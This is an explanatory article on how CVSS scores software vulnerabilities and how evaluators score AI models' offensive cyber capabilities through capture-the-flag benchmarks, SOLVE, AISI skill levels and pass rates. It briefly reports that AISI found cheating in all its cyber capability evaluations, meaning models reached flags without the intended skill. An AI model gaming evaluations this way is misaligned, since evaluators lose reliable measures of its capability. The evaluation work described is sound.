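# What vulnerability severity scoring teaches about scoring AI cyber capabilities

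## How CVSS scores a software vulnerability

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an open standard for rating the severity of security flaws in software or hardware on a scale from 0 to 10. Software makers, government agencies and corporate security teams have used it for about two decades, often to decide which flaws to repair first. AI developers and government institutes now have the related task of rating how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and at least one widely used scheme for this takes its 0 to 10 scale and its bands from CVSS.

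### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the public record

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break its security. Security here means confidentiality (only authorized people can read the data), integrity (nobody can alter the data without permission) and availability (the system works when its users need it). An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and attackers may never use an exploit that a researcher has developed. When attackers use an exploit against real targets, security professionals call this exploitation in the wild.

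Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities receive an identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that people in different organizations know they are discussing the same flaw. The catalog holds one record for each vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, and partner organizations assign the identifiers and publish the records. By its 25th anniversary, the program had more than 400 partners in 40 countries, many of them companies that make the affected products.

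A CVE record may contain little more than a description. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in each new record within about an hour (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Analysts then add details such as the affected product versions and a CVSS severity score.

For years NIST aimed to do this for every CVE, and it added its own score even when the submitter had already supplied one. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, too many for NIST to keep this up. In April, NIST (2026) announced that it would analyze only CVEs that met certain priority criteria and would no longer routinely duplicate a submitter's score. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that new disclosures had passed 100,000 for the year by mid-November. Because of NIST's change, a reader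 who looks up a CVE is now more likely to find only the submitter's score.

### From an advisory council to an industry standard

In July 2003 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president, commissioned a common method for scoring vulnerabilities. Symantec, Cisco, Internet Security Systems and the emergency response center at Carnegie Mellon University already ranked flaws, but each used its own criteria, so customers could not compare the results. NIAC's *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004) set out version 1. Its designers wanted a system that was simple, free for anyone to use, and able to describe any vulnerability in any kind of information system. They also presented the score as a measure of "severity and risk", but NIST has since stated on its *Vulnerability Metrics* page that CVSS "is not a measure of risk".

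The council asked for an organization to manage the system permanently, and in 2005 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US-based non-profit with members worldwide, took it over. A special interest group of security professionals within FIRST maintains it.

Users found faults in version 1 as soon as they began using it in earnest. Reid, Mell and Scarfone (2007) acknowledge in *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* that its designers had not put it through broad peer review. Scores clustered around a few values, and some serious vulnerabilities scored very low. For example, a vulnerability that caused the complete loss of one security property could score only 2.3. Mell and Scarfone (2007), in *Improving the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, scored a large set of vulnerabilities with version 1 and judged the system useful but deficient in several ways.

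FIRST released CVSS version 2 in 2007 and version 3.0 in 2015. Version 3.1 followed in 2019, with clearer definitions and the same base equation. Version 4.0, which redesigned the scoring method, came out on November 1, 2023, according to Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release*. The version 3.1 formula is short enough to work out by hand and shows what goes into a score.

### The eight base metrics

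To score a vulnerability under version 3.1, an analyst first answers eight multiple-choice questions, which FIRST calls the base metrics. They cover only the properties of the flaw that stay constant over time and across users' systems. Each answer has a fixed number. The table lists the answers and their numbers from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*.

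| Metric | What the analyst judges | Answers and their numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85; Low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes); High 0.27 (0.5 if scope changes) |
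| User interaction | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed; selects the version of the formula |
| Confidentiality | Loss of secrecy | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity | Loss of trustworthiness of data | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Availability | Loss of access to the system | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

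Some of these answers have meanings a newcomer would not guess. "Adjacent" means, for example, that the attacker must be on the same local network or within Bluetooth range. "Local" covers both an attacker who is logged in to the machine and one who sends the victim a malicious document and persuades them to open it. Scope changes when a flaw in one component lets the attacker damage something under a different security authority. For example, a program confined to a sandbox (a walled-off area of the computer) may be able to reach the operating system outside.

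Analysts also make assumptions that push the score toward the worst reasonable case. FIRST tells them to assume that the attacker has already found the vulnerability and knows the target system well, so the effort of discovering a flaw does not affect its score. If the attack works only against a particular configuration, analysts score the product as though it were in that configuration.

In principle, the effort of writing an exploit also does not affect the score. Version 1 was unclear on this point, and during work on version 2 the special interest group voted to reword the complexity metric to measure how easy an attack is once exploit code exists. Reid and colleagues record two reasons for the change. Analysts cannot easily tell how hard an exploit is to write, and once a worm is circulating, its author's effort makes no difference to the machines it infects.

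The eight answers form a vector string, a line of abbreviations that FIRST requires publishers to give alongside the score. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over a network, at will, without privileges or help from a user, and doing so causes total loss of all three security properties. The flaw's string contains AV:N for a Network attack vector, AC:L for Low attack complexity, and a similar pair for each of the other six metrics. Such a flaw lets an attacker anywhere on the internet take complete control of a server. Its vector is one of the four most common in the NVD, according to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022).

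### Working the formula

The formula turns seven of the answers into two sub-scores, one for impact and one for exploitability, and adds them. Where scope is unchanged, it reads as follows, with each metric shortened to its initials:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

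If the impact is zero, the base score is zero however easy the attack.

For the server flaw, each of the three impact metrics is 0.56, so the bracket is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.915. Multiplying by 6.42 gives an impact sub-score of 5.87. The exploitability sub-score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

If the attacker instead needs local access and everything else stays the same, the first factor in the exploitability product falls from 0.85 to 0.55. Exploitability drops to 2.52, and the sum of impact and exploitability, 8.39, rounds up to 8.4. The score would be 8.8 for an attack from an adjacent network and 6.8 for one that required physical contact with the machine.

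Because the impact formula multiplies the three losses together inside the bracket, each additional loss adds less than the one before. A network flaw that causes total loss of confidentiality alone scores 7.5. Adding total loss of integrity raises the score to 9.1, and adding total loss of availability raises it to 9.8, the highest score possible without a change of scope. At that maximum, impact supplies about 60% of the total and exploitability about 40%.

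When the scope changes, CVSS uses a longer impact formula, which includes a term raised to the 15th power, and multiplies the sum of the two sub-scores by 1.08. The server flaw's total would then exceed the maximum of 10, so it would score 10.0.

FIRST assigns verbal ratings to ranges of the score. A score of 0 is None, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical. The network version of the example is Critical and the local version is High. Publishers do not have to use these labels. The equation's designers also used the ranges as targets when they created it.

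### How experts and mathematicians made the equation

The people who maintain CVSS set the numbers in its formula by judgment, rather than deriving them from records of attacks or losses. The surviving papers from version 2 show in some detail how the maintainers turned their judgment into numbers.

The special interest group first split the base score into impact and difficulty, and agreed on verbal rules for ranking the possible combinations within each part. Under one rule, a vulnerability that caused a complete loss of any one property should rank above those that caused only partial losses, unless all three properties were partially lost. The group then set target scores of 10 for complete loss of all three properties, 7 for complete loss of only one, and 3 for partial loss of only one.

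James Yen, a statistician at NIST, looked for a formula that would reproduce the targets. He settled on the bracketed expression still used in version 3.1, with one number for a partial loss, another for a complete loss and a constant that makes the maximum 10. He wrote that "doing trial and error gives one plausible set of parameters". With his values, 0.275 and 0.660, the formula gave 10, 6.87 and 2.86 for the three targets. He thought two of the higher scores were still too close together, but the adjustment that would have separated them pushed more common scores together, so he left them.

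The group had agreed that losses of confidentiality and integrity deserve somewhat more weight than loss of availability, because stolen data cannot be recalled and altered data is hard to detect and repair. But every draft of the equation that Reid and colleagues reproduce gives the three properties the same numbers, and so does version 3.1.

The weight of the attack vector changed even more. Under the group's rules, it was supposed to matter very little, because much malware already exploited flaws requiring local access. In the first draft of version 2, changing the worst possible network flaw into a local one lowered its score by less than 0.2 points. The same change lowered the score by 2.8 points in the last recorded draft, compared with 3.0 under the version 1 formula and 1.4 under version 3.1. These differences come entirely from the committee's weights, since the two flaws are the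 same in every case.

The group developed version 3 more systematically, as Mell and colleagues describe. Between 2014 and 2015, its members collected real vulnerabilities, wrote a vector for each, and used their expertise to sort the vectors into five severity levels: Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High and Critical. This produced a partial lookup table covering a small number of the 2,592 vectors that the eight metrics allow. The group then hired mathematicians from Deloitte & Touche to find an equation that would score every hand-sorted vector within the range for its severity level.

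The experts had used five labels, but the published scale has only four bands above zero, so the contractors could put a MedLow vector in either Low or Medium, and a MedHigh vector in either Medium or High, whichever fitted best.

Even with that freedom, the group could not find an equation that fit all the vectors. According to FIRST, changing a parameter to correct one misplaced vector displaced others, sometimes by more. The group therefore agreed, as it had for version 2, to accept a deviation of up to 0.5 points, and wrote that figure into the specification. FIRST says, for example, that a combination the experts rated High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. In the published bands, those scores range from Medium to Critical.

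This "acceptable deviation" is how far the worst-fitting vector's score falls outside the range that the experts assigned it to. A vector labeled High that scores 7.1 has a deviation of zero, because 7.1 lies inside the High band, and one that scores 9.3 has a deviation of 0.4, its distance from the top of the band. Mell and colleagues make clear that the figure is not a margin of error of plus or minus half a point on every score. It also describes only the vectors that the experts sorted by hand. For the rest, the group assumed that an equation that fitted the sample would give sensible results, and checked a selection of those results.

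Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because FIRST did not publish the underlying data. The specification also gives no reason for the particular constants or for the 15th power. Mell and colleagues treat the equation as an opaque box to test from the outside, and they later found that it tracks the opinions of twelve of the group's members fairly closely. That is a reasonable way to test whether the formula reproduces what its maintainers think. The fitting procedure does not show whether the maintainers are right about which flaws matter most.

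### The optional metrics

The designers meant the base score to be used with two other groups of metrics, temporal and environmental, which adjust it for circumstances it leaves out. CVSS has included both groups since version 1.

The temporal metrics cover things that change as a vulnerability ages. Version 3.1 has three: how mature the available exploit code is, whether a fix exists, and how confident analysts are in the report of the flaw. Each multiplies the base score by a value between 0.91 and 1, so the temporal score never exceeds the base score. If nobody has produced exploit code for the 9.8 server flaw and its vendor has issued an official patch, the temporal score is 8.5. If working exploit code then spreads as a worm, the score rises to 9.4. Version 4.0 calls this group the threat metrics.

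The organization that runs the vulnerable system sets the environmental metrics. Its analysts can raise or lower the weight of confidentiality, integrity and availability according to what they use the system for, and can override any base metric that does not match their setup. FIRST gives the example of a service that runs with administrator privileges by default but that one organization runs with reduced privileges. An intruder would gain much less there, so the analyst might change all three impacts from High to Low. For the server flaw, this lowers the score from 9.8 to 7.3.

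The work is divided this way because vendors and bulletin analysts understand the flaw, while only the user of a product knows where it sits on the network and what depends on it. NIAC called the environmental score the final one and recommended that every US federal department compute it when repairing vulnerabilities. But publishers typically release only the base metrics, as FIRST notes, and leave each organization to work out the rest.

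## How AI cyber capabilities are scored

A CVSS score describes a software flaw. Published AI "cyber scores", as people loosely call them, describe three different things. The first is the difficulty of a task, such as a hacking puzzle that an evaluator rates 7.5 out of 10. The second is a model's ability, such as a 60% success rate on a set of puzzles. The third is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires specified safeguards. Each developer sets its own thresholds.

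Evaluators usually measure a model's ability by the difficulty of the tasks it solves, and developers then compare that ability with their thresholds. If evaluators misjudge how hard the tasks are, the mistake can affect decisions about safeguards.

### Capture-the-flag benchmarks and pass rates

Many tests of AI models' hacking skills use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared target and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. People have competed in them since the 1993 DEFCON hacker conference. They suit automated testing because a program can check the submitted flag against the correct one.

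*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, made up of 40 challenges from four competitions. In one challenge, the target is a web server that asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. The solver receives the server's source code. One file reveals the username and password. Another checks the one-time code with a comparison that ignores differences between types of data, so a solver can get past it by sending a true-or-false value instead of digits. A model scores 1 if it submits the flag and 0 otherwise. To allow partial credit, the researchers also split each challenge into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. In one run, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions on this challenge correctly.

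The model interacts with the target through software called a scaffold. The scaffold passes the model's commands to a Linux machine, returns the output, and repeats the cycle until the model submits the flag or reaches its limit on steps or text.

Because a model's output is partly random, evaluators run each challenge several times. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The US institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench challenges. Pass@1, the average success rate across all attempts, was 34.5%. Pass@10, the share of challenges solved at least once in ten attempts, was 45%, or 18 challenges. Pass@10 is more relevant for an attacker who can immediately see whether an attack has worked and try again.

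The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports pass rates as the main statistic from its tests of unreleased models, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Its researchers warn in the same work that a pass rate shows what a model achieved but not how, and that bugs in the test software can distort it. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A captured flag therefore doesn't always prove that a model has the skill the challenge's author meant to test.

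A model's pass rate also depends on its scaffold and its budget, which evaluators usually count in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The researchers warn that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could carry it past a capability threshold. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on one model's scaffold raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points.

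### Two ways to grade a challenge

A pass rate means little without some idea of how hard the challenges are. Evaluators can have an expert judge the difficulty, or they can measure how well people do on the challenges.

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) relies on human judgement to rate difficulty. Its 200 challenges come from New York University's annual CSAW competition, whose organizers give each challenge between 1 and 500 points. Shao and colleagues call these points "a subjective assessment" by experienced challenge creators. This method takes little effort, and organizers can rate a new challenge before anyone has attempted it. But creators at different competitions have different ideas of what deserves 100 points or the label "hard", so their ratings are difficult to compare.

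Cybench uses an experimental measure called first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve a challenge in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In 2024 they were a good predictor of how well AI models performed. Without the help of the smaller questions, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker challenges succeeded.

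But first solve time depends on more than difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* (2025) points out that teams choose the order in which they attempt challenges, and that some are asleep when a competition opens. The time also includes any long calculations a program has to run, which require no skill. Strong teams solve a challenge faster than weak ones, so times from different competitions are not strictly comparable. The two government institutes add that team sizes varied between Cybench's four competitions, and that one competition supplied times only for its top eight teams. A new challenge has no solve time until enough people have competed on it.

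*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) tests whether models can find bugs that crash a program. It rates the difficulty of each challenge by the results of a fixed panel of three models, rather than people. If none of the three produces a crash, the challenge receives the top coefficient of 5. If only one does, and it finds no more than two distinct crashes, the coefficient is 4. This measures difficulty for AI directly, but it doesn't relate that difficulty to human skill. A different panel could also produce different ratings for the same challenges.

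### SOLVE

Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for dangerous cyber capabilities, designed SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits) to make judgements of difficulty more consistent. It wanted to compare challenges from different sources without holding a competition, and to be able to say, for example, that a model can "consistently solve" challenges of difficulty 3, struggles at 5 and cannot solve those at 7. The published version is 0.5, and Irregular describes SOLVE as a framework for making judgements, not an objective score.

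As in CVSS, the scorer answers set questions and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. The questions fall under four components.

| Component | What the scorer judges |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How hard the code is to put into readable form; how hard it is to understand; how much there is; how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaw or chain of flaws is; how many types of flaw are involved; whether the flaw sits in one function or depends on several parts of a system |
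| Exploit development | How hard the main logic of the exploit is; how many techniques it needs; how hard it is to deliver the exploit to the target |
| Expert knowledge | How much specialist knowledge the solver needs, for example in cryptography |

SOLVE scores each of the four components from 0 to 10, then combines the scores with a version of a "smooth maximum", a function whose result stays close to the highest of its inputs. Suppose a challenge scores 2 for code analysis, 2 for discovery, 8 for exploit development and 1 for expert knowledge. The average is 3.25, which would make the challenge look easy. The smooth maximum is around 8, which is more sensible because a solver who cannot write the exploit will not reach the flag, however simple the code is to read.

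Irregular suggests dividing the scale into bands in the same fashion as CVSS, and the cut-offs are identical.

| Score | CVSS severity | SOLVE difficulty | Who can usually solve the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–3.9 | Low (None at exactly 0) | Easy | A newcomer to security research |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | Medium | An experienced security researcher |
| 7.0–8.9 | High | Hard | An expert security researcher |
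| 9.0–10.0 | Critical | Expert | Someone with top security research skills |

The resemblance can mislead because the two scores measure different things. SOLVE measures the effort of finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it, which CVSS leaves out, but not the damage the exploit could do. An easier attack raises a CVSS score but lowers a SOLVE score. An obvious bug in fifty lines of code could score 9.8 in CVSS if it gives an attacker control of a server, and still be an Easy challenge in SOLVE.

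SOLVE also applies to a complete challenge, not to a vulnerability alone. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, has no SOLVE score of its own. The scorer would need to know whether the solver is looking for bugs in OpenSSL generally or attacking a particular server, what information the solver has, and whether the aim is to read secret data or take control. A 2014 competition supplied those details in a challenge where a vulnerable web server held the flag in its memory, so SOLVE can rate that challenge. The same flaw is harder to use if the vulnerable program runs with few privileges or has protections against memory attacks, and easier if the solver gets a hint.

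SOLVE scorers must study the intended solution before they can rate a challenge, which slows the work and rules out targets whose flaws nobody has found. Version 0.5 covers only challenges in which the solver can see the code. Irregular considers some of the formulas badly tuned. For instance, disguised code that takes a lot of work to decipher does not raise the code analysis score enough. The firm has compared SOLVE scores for 16 challenges with results from a human competition, but it acknowledges that difficulty for humans and for models may come to differ greatly.

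### Scoring a whole operation

Finding and exploiting flaws is only part of a cyberattack. Intruders also have to choose targets, trick people, avoid detection and keep track of a long plan. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the method to multi-step attack scenarios and scores six capabilities:

- vulnerability research
- exploit development
- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance
- operational security, which means staying hidden
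- social engineering, which means deceiving people
- planning and orchestration

These break down into 21 narrower skills, each with a written guide to scoring it from 0 to 10. For example, when scoring the breadth of a reconnaissance task, a 0 means the challenge supplies the exact address to attack. A 5 means the task covers several kinds of source across different environments, and a 10 means the target is hardened and has active defenses against reconnaissance. Irregular left out malware development, which it treats mostly as ordinary software engineering, and anything that requires an attacker to be physically near the target.

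Scenario writers divide each scenario into steps and score the capabilities needed at each one, except for planning, which gets one score for the whole scenario. A formula combines these scores into a total that depends mostly on the hardest step. The bands are the same as in SOLVE, although an exceptionally difficult scenario can score more than 10.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step attack based on the known methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russian foreign intelligence. The hardest step, using stolen credentials to enter a second computer, scores 3.4, so every step on its own is Easy. The whole operation scores 5.4, which is Medium, because the attacker has to complete all ten steps and coordinate them. Irregular recommends reporting the step scores with the total, since two scenarios can reach 5.4 for different reasons.

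According to Irregular, "leading frontier AI labs" used SOLVE during the 18 months before SOLVE+ appeared, and the firm applies both scales to its own tests. AI developers also publish results of its evaluations. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, includes a section on an independent cyber evaluation that Irregular ran before the model's release. AISI noted in its study with Irregular that models' success rate on the firm's hard tier of tasks had risen from near zero to roughly 60% by March 2026.

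### The UK AI Security Institute's four levels

AISI rates its tasks by the kind of person who could solve them. The joint report on o1 gives the full scale, which runs from 0 for no cybersecurity skill to 6 for a well-resourced nation state. AISI's tasks cover only levels 1 to 4. It had none at the nation-state levels in 2024 because the sophistication and resources of such attackers are hard to reproduce in an automated test.

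AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives the experience each level represents and the number of tasks at each level in a 70-task set that the institute uses for comparisons over time.

| Level | Person who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little cybersecurity experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
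| Apprentice | Someone with about 1 to 3 years of cybersecurity experience | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

AISI's definitions are not entirely consistent. The summary of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* equates apprentice level with less than one year of experience.

In the 2024 exercise, the person who created or adapted a task proposed its level, and an in-house researcher then adjusted the levels to make them consistent across the set. For 15 public tasks from the CSAW competition, reviewers also had data on how human contestants performed. The levels are therefore based mainly on judgement, with some experimental evidence. Since then, AISI has timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks.

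A task can require different levels of different skills. In one challenge, the solver must break out of a restricted part of a Linux system. Reviewers rated it apprentice level for exploitation and operating systems knowledge, but non-expert level for networking. A model that fails for lack of exploitation skill also loses credit for networking, even if its networking is good enough. The institute also gave "no guarantee" that its tasks resemble the real work of a person at the stated level.

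Results at all four levels have risen steeply. In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks. In December 2024, o1 solved 79% of non-expert tasks at least once in ten attempts, and either 36% or 46% of apprentice tasks (the report gives both figures). A model first completed an expert task in the second quarter of 2025. By the third quarter, the best models averaged 50% on apprentice tasks, according to AISI.

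The largest recorded jump came in 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that this Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert tasks. Those runs used up to 50 million tokens, whereas AISI's long-running comparisons allow 2.5 million, so the figure partly reflects the higher limit. But the higher limit can't explain all of the improvement. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the model solved the institute's six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimates that each of these tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours.

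The July comparison concerned open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. AISI found that at all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two of the leading closed models from four months earlier. The comparison included only eight expert tasks, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of a model's expert score.

### From task results to a model's level

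Difficulty ratings apply to individual tasks, so to describe a model's level, an evaluator needs a rule for combining its successes and failures. In the invented example below, two models each make five attempts at each of six challenges.

| Challenge | Rated difficulty | Model A's successes | Model B's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 (Easy) | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.5 (Easy) | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 (Medium) | 5 | 5 |
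| 4 | 6.0 (Medium) | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.5 (Hard) | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 8.5 (Hard) | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 30 | | 18 | 18 |

Both models have an average success rate of 60%. Suppose the evaluator rates each model at the highest band in which it succeeds at least 80% of the time, provided it also does so in every easier band. Model A is then rated Medium, with 10 successes out of 10 on the Easy challenges and 8 out of 10 on the Medium ones. Model B succeeds only 6 times out of 10 on the Easy challenges, so it does not qualify for any band. If the evaluator lowers the requirement to 50%, Model A is still rated Medium, but Model B is now rated Hard. Model B also scores higher on pass@5, because it solves five of the six challenges at least once, compared with four for Model A.

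Irregular wants to say that a model consistently solves challenges up to a certain level, which fits Model A but not Model B. An evaluator who says this has to assume that challenges can be ranked from easy to hard and that the ranking is much the same for every solver. If that assumption holds, Model B's failures on challenges 2 and 4 are accidents. The model may have been unlucky, hit a software bug or run out of tokens, or the scorer may have rated those challenges too low. But perhaps challenges 2 and 4 require cryptography, which Model B is bad at, and challenge 5 does not. In that case the failures reveal a real weakness, and no single level describes the model well.

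Statistical methods soften the assumption but do not remove it. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3. CAISI reports that they combined its results from several benchmarks with an approach inspired by item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The simplest version of that theory gives each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d* on the same scale:

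Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *a*))

In this version, a model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and more often on easier tasks, though it can still occasionally fail them. Models A and B get exactly the same ability estimate, because when models attempt the same tasks the same number of times, the estimate depends only on their total successes. An analyst would have to examine the individual results to notice that Model B does not fit the pattern.

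Real models behave partly like Model A. In the 2024 tests, o1 and the models compared with it were more likely to succeed on Cybench challenges that human teams had solved quickly. But in all ten attempts, o1 solved a cryptography challenge with a first solve time of 42 minutes, and it never solved another with a first solve time of 29 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one of the UK institute's practitioner-level exploitation tasks, but succeeded in only one of ten attempts at a non-expert task called "my first pwnie".

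Later results show the same unevenness. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) describes a test of four scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. All four failed the same 16 challenges, which ranged from Easy to Very Hard. A fifth scaffold then solved one of those 16, so at least some failures come from the scaffold. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares successive generations of models and reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A model can therefore reach a higher level overall and still fail tasks that an older model solved.

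## Severity, capability and risk

A vulnerability's severity is how bad the flaw is in itself, based on how easily an attacker can use it and how much technical damage results. An AI model's capability is what it can do under stated test conditions, including its scaffold, tools and token budget. Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its size, for a particular party over a particular period. If a hospital and a bakery run the same flawed program, the flaw is equally severe for both, but their risks differ.

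An analyst can study severity and capability in a laboratory. Risk also depends on who wants to attack, which systems they can reach and what the victims stand to lose.

### The parts of a risk

The simplest way to quantify risk is as expected loss, which is the probability of a successful attack in the period multiplied by what the attack would cost. Threat and exposure help determine the probability. The table defines each part and shows how much of it a CVSS base score covers.

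| Part of the risk | What an assessor needs to know | What the base score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might attack, with what skills and motives, and whether attacks have begun | Nothing; the scorer assumes an attacker who knows the target well |
| Exposure | Whether attackers can reach this particular system, and how many systems like it the organization has | Only how remote an attacker could be in principle |
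| Likelihood | The probability of a successful attack in the period | Only how easy an attack would be if someone tried |
| Consequence | What the victim would lose, such as money, services or lives | Only the technical loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability |

*Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017) describes risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and loss. Art Manion ranks loss as the most influential, then threat, then vulnerability. He calls the CVSS base metrics, which describe only the vulnerability, "nearly irrelevant". Manion managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's emergency response center, and belonged to the group that maintains CVSS, but his ranking is an opinion and he offered no data for it.

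### Two flaws that score 9.8

Suppose two organizations each find a flaw with the same vector as the 9.8 server flaw described earlier. One is in a laboratory computer that controls an instrument, has no network connection and sits in a locked room. The other is in a gateway, the device that employees use to reach their company's network from the internet, and criminals are already using the same flaw to break into other companies. The figures below are invented.

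| | Laboratory computer | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Probability of a successful attack within a year | 0.1% | 60% |
| Loss if the attack succeeds | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Expected loss | $20 | $1.2 million |

The expected losses differ by a factor of 60,000. An organization that owned both machines and went by base scores alone would have no reason to repair the gateway first.

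The optional CVSS metrics capture some of the difference. Suppose patches exist for both flaws. For the laboratory computer, the analyst changes the attack vector from Network to Physical and records that nobody has produced exploit code, which lowers the version 3.1 score to 5.9. For the gateway, the analyst records that reliable, automated exploit code is widely available, and the score is 9.4. The gateway now correctly ranks first, but CVSS still has no field for a probability or a sum of money.

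CERT/CC used to fill in every metric of version 2. Manion's slides show that adjusting the base scores with the temporal and environmental metrics reduced the share of its vulnerabilities rated High from 47% to 8% and raised the share rated Low from 8% to 62%. One of the environmental metrics, Target Distribution, could lower a score sharply when few systems were vulnerable, but version 3 removed it.

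Base scores can also understate a risk. Heartbleed had a version 2 base score of only 5.0, which CERT/CC's adjustments raised to 6.4. SecurityWeek's *Stop Using CVSS to Score Risk* discusses a medical device flaw that scored 5.8, although an attacker could have used it to change a patient's dose and possibly kill the patient. The researchers thought the score was too low, while manufacturers argued that it meant the flaw might not need an urgent fix. The column, written by someone who had contributed to CVSS, argues that both sides were wrong to read the score as a measure of risk.

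### Rules that treated severity as risk

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets security requirements for businesses that handle card payments. It adopted CVSS version 2 in September 2007. According to FIRST (2019), merchants then had to show that none of their computer systems had a vulnerability scoring 4.0 (the bottom of the Medium band) or more.

The current rule is narrower. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can entities be PCI DSS compliant if they have performed vulnerability scans* explains that businesses must scan their systems at least once every three months. An external scan, which examines systems that face the internet, generally fails if it finds any vulnerability scoring 4.0 or higher. Young's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* explains that businesses assign their own risk levels to flaws on internal systems and act accordingly. An external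 scan can therefore pass despite a flaw scoring 3.9 that criminals are using, yet fail because of a flaw scoring 4.0 that they have never used.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set a similar rule for civilian federal agencies. Its *Binding Operational Directive 19-02* (2019) gave them 15 days to fix a Critical vulnerability and 30 days to fix a High one. A 2015 directive had set a 30-day limit for critical vulnerabilities only. CISA scanned the agencies' systems itself and counted the days from when it first detected a flaw. An agency that missed a deadline had three working days to return a plan listing the obstacles and an expected completion date, and CISA could raise the matter with the agency's senior leaders. ExecutiveGov reported that BOD 26-04 replaced the 2019 directive in June 2026.

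CISA called base scores alone "insufficient to drive prioritization" in its answers to agencies' questions. It encouraged agencies to look first for flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and then to apply the environmental metrics where they could. CISA left this to the agencies because it could not know the conditions on each agency's network. But the deadlines still depended on the severity rating. An agency might sensibly have postponed fixing a High flaw on a minor website to fix a Medium flaw on an essential system, but it would then have missed a deadline.

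CISA's directive and the current card rule account for exposure by covering only systems that attackers can reach from the internet. The isolated laboratory computer would never have appeared in CISA's scans. For the systems that did appear, though, the deadlines did not depend on whether anyone was attacking a flaw or what the agency would lose in an attack.

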